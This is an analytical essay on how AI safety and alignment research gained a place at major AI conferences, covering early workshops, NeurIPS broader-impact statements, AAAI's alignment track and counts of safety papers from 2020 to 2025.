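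Toby Walsh and Sven Koenig, who both edited papers from the early AAAI workshops, have since edited the proceedings of the whole conference, Walsh in 2025 (AAAI, 2025) and Koenig in 2026 (AAAI, 2026). This is weaker evidence of the workshops' influence than it may seem, because Koenig had already chaired AAAI's programme in 2015, before editing any workshop papers. The workshops may have benefited more from Koenig's standing than Koenig did from them.

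The same doubt applies to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI's risks. Silva's bibliography gives a long list of its contributors, including five people who organised events between 2015 and 2020: Conitzer, Thomas Dietterich, David Duvenaud, John McDermid and Stuart Russell. Most were prominent before the first workshop. Hadfield-Menell, who was a student in 2016, is a better example of someone whose career the workshops might have helped.

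At least four of the 66 papers in AAAI's 2025 alignment track have an author who spoke at or helped organise one of the workshops, as do at least two of the 106 papers in 2026. This count is only a lower limit on the workshops' influence, because it leaves out students who attended and the speakers' own students. Even so, most of the track's authors probably didn't come to the subject through the workshops.

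### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The new rules, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required authors to consider "both positive and negative outcomes" and allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Michael Littman explains that the ordinary reviewers judged only the technical contribution but could flag an ethical concern, and a flagged paper also had to satisfy reviewers with expertise in ethics.

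In 2020, NeurIPS sent only 13 papers to its ethics advisers. It rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the statement or removed problematic data. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the conference received 9,467 submissions that year, so ethical review affected the decision on roughly one in a thousand.

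The idea dates back to at least March 2018, when Brent Hecht and colleagues, writing for the Future of Computing Academy of the Association for Computing Machinery, proposed that reviewers require authors to discuss all reasonable impacts of their work, good and bad. They compared computer scientists to doctors who write about the benefits of a treatment and ignore its side effects. The NeurIPS rule closely resembles their proposal. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, credit the conference's programme chairs with introducing the rule.

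There is no documented link between the rule and the safety workshops. According to the page for the December 2020 workshop on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2020), the rule was a response to growing concern about harmful research and researchers' conduct, including in work published at NeurIPS. People from the safety workshops did support the general idea. Andrew Critch and David Krueger, who had each helped organise a safety workshop, quoted Hecht's proposal at length in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* in June 2020, and Russell helped organise the December workshop. But NeurIPS had announced the rule before the paper or the workshop.

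The requirement lasted one year. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist in 2021. Ethical review continued on a larger scale. In 2025 the conference had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025).

### Safety in the main tracks by 2025

Silva's figures cover four general conferences (AAAI, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR), three on language processing and three on ethics, but not IJCAI.

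| | 2020 | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-track papers | 6,946 | 16,935 | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 |
| On safety | 34 | 126 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Share | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The growth of the conferences explains little of this increase. If safety papers had kept their 2020 share of all papers, there would have been about 99 of them in 2025.

The level of safety work depends heavily on what counts as safety. Silva includes work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems but leaves out the reliability of narrower ones, so much of the work at the reliability workshops and SafeAI would not count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition for many of the same conferences. Silva compared the two classifications on 1,882 papers that Roytburg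 and Miller had called safety, and agreed about only 27 per cent. Silva put another 31 per cent in a category for reliability and explanation. By the broader definition, safety was less marginal in 2020 than it appears in the table.

In Silva's count, 72 per cent of safety papers are mainly about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as people want. Only 28 of 2,182 papers are mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of an untrustworthy model. Silva's conclusion that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent seems too strong, because another 113 papers are about supervising systems that are hard for people to check. Silva also counts each paper under only one main subject, so a method for detecting deception inside a network could count as interpretability.

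### Tracks, workshops and separate conferences

AAAI has gone furthest in giving alignment a formal place. In its call for the 2025 alignment track, it said it wanted to treat alignment problems as "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". AAAI says alignment will be one of three technical tracks in 2027, alongside the main track and one on social impact. Papers in the alignment track go through AAAI's regular submission procedure and appear in its proceedings, unlike some workshop papers.

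The track is still small. Its 66 papers in 2025 were about 2 per cent of the 3,182 that Silva counted at AAAI that year. It grew by 61 per cent to 106 papers in 2026, while the number of submissions AAAI reviewed nearly doubled to roughly 23,000. The track's label is also loose, since the 2026 papers include work on how well language models write Chinese essays, on diagnosing skin cancer and on attacking programs that predict share prices.

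Workshop organisers now face much more competition for a place at the machine learning conferences. The 2026 figures come from *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) and from the list of this December's workshops at NeurIPS (NeurIPS, 2026).

| Conference | Valid proposals | Accepted | "Safety", "alignment" or "aligned" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 (18%) | 3 |
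| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 (22%) | 4 |

For comparison, NeurIPS accepted 25 per cent of main-track papers in 2025. Neu and Paquette thought that about 70 of the ICML proposals would have made great workshops, and had to choose among them partly by taste. A workshop's acceptance therefore reflects the chairs' priorities more than it did in 2015, and the number of accepted workshops is a weaker measure of demand.

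Title words are again a poor guide. Of the four NeurIPS workshops found by the search, one is about personalised memory for AI systems and another about children's safety. The search also misses ICML's workshops on mechanistic interpretability and technical AI governance, and one at NeurIPS on the security of language models. Even with these included, safety is a modest part of the programme, but it's much more common than in 2018, when neither conference had a workshop mainly about safety or alignment.

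Of the three series that began at AAAI and IJCAI, AIES is still running, but it is unclear whether SafeAI and AISafety are. The call for papers in AIES (2026) covers subjects from the surveillance of workers to the environmental harms of AI, and by Silva's count AIES papers rose from 68 in 2020 to 238 in 2025. Newer meetings have no parent conference. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists the third Technical AI Safety Conference, a free one-day event in Oxford in May 2026. IASEAI, the conference for which Roytburg and Miller wrote their paper, covers safety and ethics together. Both are much smaller than NeurIPS, which had about 26,400 registrants in 2025, nearly seven times its attendance in 2015.

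### Would it have happened without the workshops?

Fairness offers a rough comparison. Its workshops began in December 2014, a month before AAAI's on ethics, so by 2020 both subjects had had a similar amount of time. Silva found 318 papers on AI ethics in the main tracks that year. About 40 per cent of ethics papers are on fairness, which suggests roughly 130 fairness papers, nearly four times the number on safety. Five years of workshops evidently did not determine how many main-track papers a subject had. The positions changed after 2022, and in 2025 safety overtook the whole of ethics, by 1,282 papers to 1,213, without a comparable change in its workshops.

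Language models can explain both the timing and the choice of subjects. Red-teaming, for instance, needs a model that people can talk to and try to mislead. The theoretical work that was most distinctive of the early workshops, on how an ideal agent would reason and choose, barely grew during the boom. Silva calls this category agent foundations. It went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, while its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

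Researchers' opinions probably did not hold safety back. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of people who had published at NIPS the year before, in which 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks and only 12 per cent wanted less. Few respondents could have attended a safety workshop by then. Yet four years later the main tracks had hardly any papers on the subject, perhaps because sympathetic researchers had no suitable systems to experiment on.

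Money from AI companies is another plausible cause, but it is harder to test because the counts don't include who paid for each paper. Silva argues that the companies' safety policies determine which tests people build, and that these tests in turn affect which research gets funding. A company selling a chatbot would want research on preventing its misuse, but a student with a free model could do much of the same work cheaply.

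The argument for the workshops therefore rests mostly on what they did before 2022. They gave a few young researchers an audience, somewhere to publish and experience of running a meeting, at a time when senior figures such as Andrew Ng thought the subject belonged elsewhere. When conferences later wanted an alignment track, there were already people who could define its scope and judge its papers. This could matter a good deal even if the workshops added few papers to the total, though AAAI might have found equally good chairs without them.

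Critch and Krueger's 2020 report supports a less favourable view of the workshops, which they had helped to run. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. One reason they suggested was that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller problems, so researchers explain it in those terms. The workshops on "reliable" machine learning had done the same, which let people who disliked the subject of existential risk keep avoiding it.

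Separate meetings may also have divided the field. AAAI's early workshops had covered machine ethics, jobs and superintelligence together. From 2020 to 2025, AIES and the other two ethics conferences in Silva's study published only 63 safety papers in total. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two groups, and Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact depends on a handful of people. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, those best-connected authors still lay on 53 per cent of the chains. Most of that dependence therefore comes from the general pattern of co-authorship in AI, and would probably exist even if everyone had stayed at the same workshop.
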